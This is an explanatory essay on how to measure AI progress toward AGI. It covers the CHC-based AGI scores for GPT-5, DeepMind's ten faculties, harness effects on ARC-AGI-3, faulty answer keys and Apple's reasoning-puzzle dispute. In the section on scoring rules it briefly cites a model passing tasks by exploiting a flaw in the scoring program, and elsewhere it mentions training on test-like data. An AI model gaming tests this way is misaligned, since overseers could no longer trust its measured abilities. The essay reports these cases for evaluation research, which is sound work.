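None of these rates measures how complicated the improvements were. A sixfold gain in a year could come from one old idea applied at a larger scale, from better text, or from fifty new tricks. Epoch AI's essay compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Its author's best guess is that progress is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. Tenfold a year implies a million-fold gain between the two models, yet their algorithms don't look very different. He attributes much of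 the gain to better data and to old changes that help more at larger scales, but doubts that these explanations fully account for it.

### A tiny model for puzzles

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which has only 7 million weights. She tested it on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees two or three pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The model solved 45 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of the test and 8 per cent in the harder second version. In her comparison, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 37 and 4.9 per cent. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the work won first place among the 2025 papers.

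The model stores the question *x*, its current answer *y* and a scratchpad *z*, all as lists of numbers, and repeats a short loop:

1. Update *z* six times, using *x*, *y* and the current *z*.
2. Update *y* once, using the old *y* and the new *z*.
3. Do both steps three times, then compare *y* with the correct answer and adjust the weights.
4. Start again from the improved *y* and *z*, up to sixteen times.

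Jolicoeur-Martineau's model uses one two-layer network for all its updates, and the pseudocode for the whole method takes about thirty lines. An earlier system, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, used two larger networks that ran at different speeds. Its designers justified this with a theorem about recursions that converge and comparisons to the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau removed the second network and stopped relying on the theorem, and accuracy on very hard sudokus rose from 55 to 87 per cent. Much of the improvement came from calculating more thoroughly how to adjust the weights. With the earlier system's shortcut for that calculation, her model scored only 56.5 per cent.

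The first method that works can be much more complicated than the problem requires. Solving such puzzles did not require two coordinated processes at different speeds, though researchers who had seen only the first system might have thought it did. The simplification is better evidence about complexity than the 7 million weights, which measure the trained model and not the algorithm.

The model is very narrow, though. It needs separate training for sudokus, mazes and ARC puzzles, and it gives one fixed answer to each question, so it can't write a paragraph or hold a conversation. For ARC, it also learns a separate code for each puzzle and chooses its final answer by a vote over 1,000 recoloured, rotated or shifted copies of the puzzle. Some larger models did better at the time, including Grok 4, which scored 66.7 per cent on the first version of ARC.

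Small design choices also made a large difference. When Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced attention with a simpler component, accuracy on sudokus rose from about 75 to 87 per cent, but accuracy on large mazes fell from 85 per cent to zero. This supports the reply to Sutton that researchers still have to choose the structure. If each kind of problem needs its own choice, a general system built this way would need many such choices. Transformers trained on text show that one architecture can cover many subjects, but nobody has shown that adding this loop would improve them.

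### The case that the recipe is long

The studies of training efficiency leave out much of what AI companies now spend money on. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments for reinforcement learning, and that Surge AI, a data supplier, had revenue of more than $1 billion. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes how researchers may laboriously find or generate data when a company wants its model to do well in a particular programming language or a niche of finance. This is close to what Hanson expected from Cyc, except that the specialists supply examples instead of logical statements.

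Companies also keep many refinements secret. Amodei wrote in 2025, in a passage that Byrnes quotes, that every leading company regularly finds changes that make training more efficient. Many improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2, some by a factor of 2, and a few by a factor of 10. He guessed that together they make training roughly four times as efficient each year. It would take 38 independent improvements of 1.2 to reach a factor of 1,000, and more if their effects overlap. If leading models depend on refinements like these, the published ingredients are only part of the algorithm.

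Byrnes doubts the fourfold figure, since seven years at that rate would give a factor of about 16,000. He suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. For example, when a company buys more chips, the connections between them can become a bottleneck. If its engineers then restore the old efficiency, the benefit is already included in the growth of computing power. Byrnes also notes that such savings are limited, because no chip can be busy more than 100 per cent of the time. However, he hasn't seen the private refinements that Amodei has.

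DeepSeek came close to matching OpenAI's first reasoning model within months and with less training computation, which would have been surprising if the method had depended on hundreds of secrets. But Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek may have trained partly on the outputs of stronger models. That could have let it reproduce some of their abilities without knowing how the original developers achieved them.

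Examples that experts write specially for training count towards the 50,000-line limit, as environments do, and they can easily be longer than the code. Ten thousand expert answers of 2,000 characters each come to 20 million characters, ten times the limit. A company could test how much of this material is essential by training one model with half of its environments and expert examples and another with all of them, then comparing the two on skills that neither set covers. If they did equally well, the extra material would be teaching particular skills, and the general learner could still be short. If the first did much worse, the hand-made material would be part of what makes the model general, which would favour Hanson's side of the argument.

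## Which cognitive abilities to check, and how current systems score

Even if past advances were short to describe, we can't infer from that how many gaps are left. The claim that current methods cover *most* cognitive abilities has no clear meaning until someone lists the abilities, decides how much each one counts and sets a pass mark. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored OpenAI's GPT-5 in ten domains. GPT-5 passes eight of them if the pass mark is 40 per cent and three if it is 90 per cent.

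*AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property that lets an individual do well in a range of information-processing tasks, so one good exam result is not enough to show that a system has an ability.

### Ten domains from human intelligence tests

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which most major intelligence tests now follow. The 33 authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, and Marcus, the critic of Hassabis.

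CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and jigsaw puzzles. The first two correlate at 0.7, as do the last two, and every other pair correlates at 0.3. Factor analysis would yield a verbal factor, a visual factor and a weaker general factor, which reflects that people who do well on one test tend to do somewhat better on the others.

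Psychologists have done this with many collections of tests for over a century. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version of the result, with general intelligence at the top, 16 broad abilities in the middle and more than 80 narrow ones at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six of the broad abilities, mostly bodily ones such as smell, touch and movement. They turned the rest into ten domains worth ten points each.

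| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing clearly | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others think, adapting to unstated rules | 0 | 7 |
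| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning new associations, stories and exact sequences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas from memory quickly, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding, reasoning about and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
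| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating, scanning and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total score is 57 per cent in one version of the paper and 58 per cent in another. The table uses the 57 per cent version.

Each domain consists of smaller tests, some of them very easy for people. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues include a common sense question about what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete. Of the 47 separate scores behind GPT-5's total, 21 are full marks, 8 are partial and 18 are zero. Seven of the zeros are in speed. All three scores for long-term storage are also zero, because the model's weights don't change after release.

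The definition specifies tasks but lets evaluators choose the test questions, so they can use the best ones available at the time. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the exact questions. But two evaluators can reach different totals for the same model, so a difference of one or two points between models means little.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that strength in one domain can hide weakness in another. For example, a model with a long context can hold an entire code base in working memory and appear to have learned it. They call such workarounds "capability contortions" and expect this one to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

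### Other weights, other totals

With equal weights, the total also depends on how abilities are divided into domains. McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, but Hendrycks and colleagues split it into two domains. If we merge them, GPT-5 scores 20 per cent on long-term memory, and its average over nine domains rises to 61 per cent. If we also drop speed, which depends partly on hardware, the average over the remaining eight is 65 per cent.

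*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes much harsher weights for a system like GPT-5. It also draws on CHC theory, but uses five domains. Half of the total is the average of quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning, and the other half is sensorimotor ability. If we take GPT-5's scores from the nearest domains in the table and give it nothing for sensorimotor ability, which Hendrycks and colleagues didn't test, the result is

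$$0.5\times\frac{1.0+0.7+0.4+1.0}{4}+0.5\times 0\approx 0.39$$

A language model without a body could never score above 50 per cent on this scale, however well it reasoned.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) fairly assesses the CHC approach. Because psychologists fixed the list of domains for other reasons, AI researchers can't quietly change it to suit a result. But they still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, the conditions for testing memory, and the rule for combining the scores.

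### When one ability is missing altogether

The rule for combining scores makes the largest difference. An average allows strengths to make up for weaknesses, so ten points in mathematics cancel out a zero in long-term storage. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs to be at least adequate in every domain. His measure uses the generalized mean. If *s<sub>i</sub>* is the score in domain *i*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then

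$$M_p=\left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

The number *p* controls how much a high score can offset a low one. At *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest scores. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. His final score is the average of *M<sub>p</sub>* over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

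With the scores in the table, the calculation for GPT-5 goes like this:

1. At *p* = 1, the scores add up to 5.7, so the average is 57 per cent.
2. At *p* = 0.5, the average of the square roots is about 0.70, and squaring it gives 49 per cent.
3. At *p* = 0, the product is 0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.000001 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3, or about 7.3 × 10<sup>−9</sup>. Its tenth root is 15 per cent.
4. At *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1, the result is practically zero.
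5. The average over the whole range of *p* is about 23 per cent.

Fourati used the version with a total of 58 per cent and got 24 per cent. GPT-4 falls from 27 to 7 per cent.

Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious gap. Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that a system could score 90 per cent overall and still be severely limited by amnesia, so they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

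But the low result depends heavily on the arbitrary millionth. If we replace the zero with one hundredth rather than a millionth, the geometric mean rises from 15 to 39 per cent and the final score from 23 to 36. Fourati chose the millionth to keep the calculation stable and says it is too small to affect the scores, but for a model with a zero, it affects the score more than any of the model's other results.

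The measure also gives absurd results for some people. A blind person who scored zero in visual processing and full marks in every other domain would average 90 per cent but get a final score of only about 38, despite clearly having general intelligence.

Fourati supports his measure with outside tests. GPT-5 scored about 10 to 18 per cent on the second version of the ARC puzzles, depending on the setting, which is closer to his measure's 24 than to 58. This support is weak because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and the same comparison with harder puzzles would have supported a lower number.

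Fourati's measure is more useful for showing how much could depend on a single gap. He simulates a model that scores 30 per cent on long-term storage and is otherwise the same as GPT-5. With the scores in the table, that change raises the average by only three points, from 57 to 60, but more than doubles Fourati's final score, from 23 to about 54. If one simple memory mechanism produced the improvement, it would be a small step by the average but most of the progress since GPT-4 by Fourati's measure.

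I think the average is the better of the two for the coverage claim, which is about how much of cognition current methods cover and allows for some gaps. Whether a system could take over a person's job is a different question, because a single missing ability may well be enough to prevent it.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (March 2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, including Legg, published Google DeepMind's list. They criticise earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with people. Their list draws more widely on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, and has eight basic faculties and two that combine them. The right-hand column below shows roughly how it matches the first list.

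| Faculty | What it means | Nearest part of the CHC-based list |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information | Visual and auditory processing |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions | Writing, voice, image generation |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | No domain of its own |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills from experience or instruction | Long-term storage |
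| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time | General knowledge, long-term storage and retrieval |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | On-the-spot reasoning |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Avoiding made-up answers, in part |
| Executive functions | Planning, inhibition and flexibility | Planning (1 point), adaptation (1 point) |
| Problem solving (composite) | Finding effective solutions in particular subjects | Mathematics, in part |
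| Social cognition (composite) | Interpreting social information and responding suitably | Inferring what others think (2 points) |

The two lists weight some abilities very differently. Planning is worth one point in a hundred on the first list but makes up a major part of one of the ten faculties on the second. Mathematics is a whole domain on the first list and only one kind of problem solving on the second. A model that is excellent at mathematics but plans badly would therefore look better on the first. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring speed separately, because it depends partly on hardware and networks.

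They propose to test a system in three stages:

1. Give it a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that the model can't have seen them in training, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They get the same instructions, response format and tools as the system.
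3. For each faculty, calculate what share of the people the system outperforms. If it beats 620 of 1,000 people on memory, it is at the 62nd percentile there.

The result is a profile of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. According to Burnell and colleagues, a system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real tasks, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample. A profile is clearly better than a total score because researchers don't have to decide how to weight planning against perception, though they still have to decide how to combine different tasks within a faculty.

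Burnell and colleagues want to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, so a product that looks up facts in a database would take the test with its database. Hendrycks and colleagues regard such a database as a workaround for unreliable memory. Scores with and without the database are both worth recording, because the first applies to the product people use and the second is better evidence of what the learning algorithm has produced.

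### The contest for missing tests

Burnell and colleagues couldn't profile a real system because several faculties lacked good tests, so their paper profiles three hypothetical ones. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, therefore announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Entrants had a month to design tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition.

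A test of metacognition called GAUGE won one of the four grand prizes, according to Eros Innovation's July press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026). GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, and whether it declines to answer when it is uncertain. These need separate scores because a model can report its uncertainty correctly and still answer instead of declining. The designers tested GAUGE on eight models from four families, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

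Turn Bench won a prize for executive functions. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, a post by one of its designers, describes two sets of simple games whose rules or goals change partway through. In one set, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. A version of Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days on a farm it could no longer finish in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and kept building. In the other set, the player has to discover which creatures beat which. All five human testers found these games trivial, but five people are far too few for the baseline Burnell and colleagues want.

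Another entrant tested planning with employee shift schedules (*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, 2026). A standard program computes the best possible schedule, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it comes. The problems have between 105 and 3,360 slots to fill.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
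| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |
| Mean of all models tested | 81.5 | 58.3 | 28.6 |

The models' ranking changes with the size of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 is last of these four on medium schedules and second on large ones, so even "planning" is too broad a category for a single ranking. Without human scores, the decline doesn't show a gap between models and people, since most people would also do badly at filling 3,360 slots without software.

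### Evidence on late-2026 models

The contest produced tests of single faculties. To combine them into a profile, researchers would have to run them all on the same models and on a large sample of people. The table from Hendrycks and colleagues stops at GPT-5, so we have to update it one ability at a time to judge the models of late 2026.

On-the-spot reasoning has clearly improved. ARC-AGI-3 (ARC Prize, 2026) consists of games without instructions, in which the player has to explore, work out the rules and plan. People can solve all the games. The best frontier model scored less than one per cent when the test came out in March 2026. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software. GPT-5's zero for adaptation, which Hendrycks and colleagues define as inferring unstated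 rules from feedback, is therefore probably out of date.

The evidence on long-term storage is older and less encouraging. Observer reports that in February Hassabis still named continual learning and long-range planning as gaps. Tests of either ability should last days or weeks, because in shorter tests a long context can make up for missing storage.

Hassabis's third complaint, inconsistency, doesn't fit neatly into either list. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a 544-prompt test of it, Humanity's First Exam, which checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). A model with a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly would score about 95 per cent on an ordinary test, but it would answer the same question correctly ten times in a row only about 60 per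 cent of the time. We could say that this model has the ability or lacks it, depending on how reliable a person would be.

By a cautious estimate, the best models of late 2026 reach a high human level in knowledge, reading, writing and mathematics, and have improved a lot at reasoning about unfamiliar problems. That makes the coverage claim plausible for work with text. It is much less certain for all ten domains, because GPT-5 scored 40 per cent or less in five of them and the newer results don't show how much scores in those five have risen.

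### Whether human categories fit machines

Both lists are based on human psychology, but a machine's abilities may divide up differently. Psychologists group tests of reading speed and reaction time together because people who are quick at one tend to be quick at the other. That pattern comes from human brains and lives, which a neural network trained on text doesn't have.

GPT-5's scores give some reason to doubt that the human categories describe AI systems well. In speed, it gets full marks for reading, writing and calculating, and none for the other seven tests. In working memory, it gets two points out of two for text, none out of two for sounds and one out of four for images. In auditory processing, it gets full marks for recognising speech and none for rhythm. A division between text and everything else would describe these results better.

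Factor analysis can also miss abilities entirely, because an ability that everyone has to the same degree produces no differences in scores and so can't appear as a factor. Almost everyone can recognise a chair from an unusual angle or remember what they did this morning, but a machine could lack these abilities. Such abilities are easy to add by hand, but then the list no longer rests only on the statistics.

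Burnell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They think it likely that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to machines, and that machines have some cognitive processes that people lack. But they reply that their list describes what a system can accomplish, whatever mechanism it uses. I find this convincing on the question of coverage. A list of what people can do is the right place to start when checking whether a machine can do the same things, even if it does them differently.

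A list of ability scores is not convincing evidence for the simplicity claim, which is about mechanisms. Turn Bench's designer says that human and machine intelligence no longer match when we look at their inner workings. Five weak domains therefore don't imply five missing mechanisms. GPT-5's low scores for visual memory, visual reasoning and scanning images could all come from processing images poorly. A single low score could also have several causes, each needing a different fix.

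Alternatively, researchers could derive the categories from the machines' own scores by giving hundreds of models the same tests and applying factor analysis to the results. But models differ greatly in size, and two 2024 studies cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, one by Ilić and Gignac and the other by Ren and colleagues, found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the computation used in pre-training. If larger models are better at everything, factor analysis will find a strong general factor that may measure little more than the amount of computation used in training. Comparing models trained with similar amounts of computation would help, but many of those share training text or were built from the same earlier model, so they aren't independent in the way that a thousand people are.

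Another alternative is to rate the tasks instead of the models. For each task, researchers write down how much it demands of various kinds, such as the number of steps to plan or the time between learning a fact and using it. They then find the level of each demand at which a model starts to fail. Item response theory, which Burnell and colleagues mention as a way to combine scores, uses a similar idea. In its simplest form, a system with ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* with probability

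$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

The system succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and about 12 per cent of the time when the task is two units harder. The shift schedules are a crude version of this with a single demand, the number of slots. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview starts to fail on them somewhere between the medium and the large problems.

Such scales describe a gap in more detail than "weak at planning" does, and researchers can use them without assuming that abilities go together as they do in people. Researchers still have to choose which demands to rate, and they will probably think first of the ones people find hard. But they can check their choice by using the ratings to predict how a model will do on new tasks. If the number of steps and the length of the delay predicted its failures better than the labels "planning" and "memory" did, those demands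 would be the better guide to what the model lacks.

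## Telling a missing ability from a failed test

A model may fail a planning test because it is bad at planning, or because it misread the instructions, ran out of space for its answer, or gave a correct answer that the answer key counts as wrong. It can also pass without being good at planning, by recalling answers from its training data or finding a shortcut that the test's designer overlooked.

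Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it did on one occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965. A tired speaker, for example, can garble a sentence whose grammar they know. Researchers observe only performance, so they have to infer competence from it.

How much a judge can infer from a failed test depends on how often models with and without the ability pass it. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it. On a badly run test, a model with the ability passes 60 per cent of the time, and a model without it passes 20 per cent of the time by guessing or remembering. A failure then lowers the probability that the model has the ability only from 50 to about 33 per cent. On a test where those pass rates are 95 and 5 per cent, a failure lowers it to 5 per cent. Repeating the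 bad test doesn't help much if a confusing format causes the failures, because the format will still be confusing.

### Eight steps

1. State the ability precisely enough to test. "Planning" is too vague, but "finding a sequence of 20 moves that reaches a given goal, without a search program" is specific enough.
2. Choose tasks that nobody can do without the ability and that need little else. A history question doesn't test memory if the system can look up the answer, and a model may fail a planning puzzle in picture form because it sees badly.
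3. Use unpublished items, as Burnell and colleagues recommend.
4. Test people under the same conditions.
5. Vary the prompt, the answer format, the tools and the harness. If the score changes a lot when something irrelevant to the ability changes, the test is partly measuring that instead.
6. Check the answer key, preferably by having experts solve the items without seeing it.
7. Read the transcripts. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers wrote down a winning strategy for every public game, then had AI coding tools compare the models' recorded reasoning with it to find where each attempt went wrong.
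8. Repeat the test, because the same model can do very differently on the same task from one attempt to the next. If it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 39 to 78 per cent.

### Apple's puzzles

A dispute from June 2025 shows what can happen when researchers skip some of these steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose difficulty could be raised one step at a time. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

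The Apple researchers compared reasoning models with ordinary versions that answer immediately. The ordinary versions did as well or better on easy puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both kinds failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed completely, those models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. On the Tower of Hanoi, they did no better when the prompt included the method for solving it. The researchers concluded that these models face a fundamental barrier to general reasoning.

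Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which lists Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later said the paper had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but two of its objections were serious.

The first was about length. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens. At ten tokens per move, the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, so no model could have listed it, however good it was at the puzzle. In some transcripts, models explained the pattern and then stopped because the full list would be too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one for 15 disks.

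The second objection was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs can't get across if the boat holds only three people. The Apple researchers included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure.

However, writing a program tests a different ability from carrying out hundreds of moves without a mistake. The standard program for the Tower of Hanoi is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model can write it from memory.

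*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated both disputed puzzles to address these objections. When given only solvable river crossings, the models solved crossings with more than 100 pairs. But they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work in stages. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,500 tokens, so the output limit can't explain that failure.

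The Apple results show only that these models became unreliable in long, exact procedures, which doesn't mean they lacked the method. A solver that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time completes 255 moves without an error in 77 per cent of attempts, but 1,023 moves in only 36 per cent. Most people would probably make a mistake somewhere in a thousand moves too, but the Apple researchers didn't test people. Their results therefore don't support the claim that the models couldn't reason. Models have improved so much since then that even the finding about long procedures needs a new test.

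### One model in two harnesses

A harness can also hide an ability. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions. After reading some of the attempts, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model therefore had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once that record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

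OpenAI then ran the model with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

A company has an obvious interest in such a result, but ARC Prize, which runs the test, later found a similar effect. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it gives the newer model's scores on both its standard harness and a "Provider Adapter" with OpenAI's two settings. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes.

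| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model's weights were the same throughout. Astra did better with the adapter at the lowest reasoning setting than without it at the highest. Oddly, in the standard column, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort. That might be chance, and repeated runs would help to settle it.

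ARC Prize defends the standard harness on the grounds that it treats all companies' models alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. Those are good reasons to use it for comparing models, but the adapter is the better test of whether Astra has the ability. The people who played these games could remember what they had just been thinking, so deleting a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage they didn't have.

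But a harness can also do some of the work for the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports a sensible rule proposed by François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allows general settings that are open to every customer, as long as the tester reports them along with the cost. OpenAI's two settings meet his conditions.

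Comparisons between models should use the same harness. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, although only Sol's score came from the standard harness. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7 on the standard harness and Sol's 7.8. The Next Web acknowledges that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. The mistake is easy to make because ARC Prize's leaderboard, *Results*, lists 99.95 per cent for GPT-6 in the same column as 7.78 for GPT-5.6 without mentioning the harness.

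### Answer keys and scoring rules

Even a well-designed test gives the wrong result if its answer key is wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. The hardest tier went from 50 problems to 43.

Not every error in a test makes a reference answer wrong, but a few wrong reference answers can make a model seem to lack an ability it has. If 10 of 50 reference answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would score 80 per cent, and researchers might spend years trying to explain the missing 20. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set.

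In February 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified and found flaws that could make scores too low or too high. In this benchmark, models try to fix faults in real software, and automatic tests check the results. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that fixed everything correctly could have lost up to 16 percentage points. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would have raised their scores.

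Auditing only the problems that models fail is efficient, but it only finds errors that lower scores. If a faulty test accepts a wrong solution, the problem looks solved and nobody examines it. Auditors should also check a random sample of the solutions that passed.

The scoring rule matters as well. ARC-AGI-3 counts how many actions a player needs, and penalises extra ones heavily. If the typical person finishes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

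$$\text{level score}=\min\left\{1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right\}$$

A model that finishes a level in 40 actions when people typically need 20 scores only 25 per cent on that level. *Schema* (2026), which tests an AI agent on these games, explains that later levels also count for more. A low total can therefore mean that a model failed most levels, or that it completed them using many more actions than people typically need. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the public games, so a score of 38.3 per cent is much closer to human performance than it looks.

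METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time. In June 2026, it gave three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the scoring rule, and said that they weren't robust. Choosing between scoring rules is often hard to avoid. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks, 10 of them by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Its success rate is 60 per cent if those 10 count as passes, 50 per cent if they count as failures, and 56 per cent if the tester leaves those tasks out.

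### Passes that don't show an ability

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could use concepts they could define. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94 per cent of the time, but after a correct definition, they failed about 40 per cent of the time when asked to write or edit an example. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme, filled in a missing line with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

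Asking for a definition is a reasonable test of people's understanding, because someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can nearly always recognise and use one. A model can produce the definition from text it has read without being able to recognise or use the scheme. But the models in this study are now old, and newer ones may do much better.

The Decoder reports a more recent experiment with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on an ARC-AGI-3 game that researchers already knew, using a harness they had made by hand. It scored zero on an unfamiliar game. Much of the first score evidently came from what people had built into the harness.

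Its successor Claude Opus 5 raised the record on ARC-AGI-3 from 7.8 to 30.2 per cent in July 2026, without a special harness. ARC Prize credited better reasoning. But Opus 5 was developed after the format had become public, so Anthropic could have trained it on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Its improvement over the previous model, Opus 4.8, was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

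Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, although his test can't show what Anthropic used, and one private benchmark can't settle the question. Still, the model stated rules before seeing any evidence for them, which suggests that it was recognising a type of game. That is a useful skill, but not the one ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to measure.

### One ability from start to finish

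The best-documented example of the whole procedure concerns whether GPT-6 Astra can work out the unstated rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, then reach the goal with no more trial and error than a typical adult.

ARC-AGI-3 suits this question well. Its games use a 64-by-64 grid and need no language or specialist knowledge, so a failure can't come from ignorance of some subject. ARC Prize counts each move that affects the game, which makes it hard to succeed by trying everything. It doesn't count reasoning steps, but people could also think for as long as they liked within a session.

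Of the 135 games, 25 are public, but Astra's scores come from 55 others that ARC Prize hasn't released for general use. Astra is therefore unlikely to have learned those games in training, though OpenAI could have trained it on similar ones.

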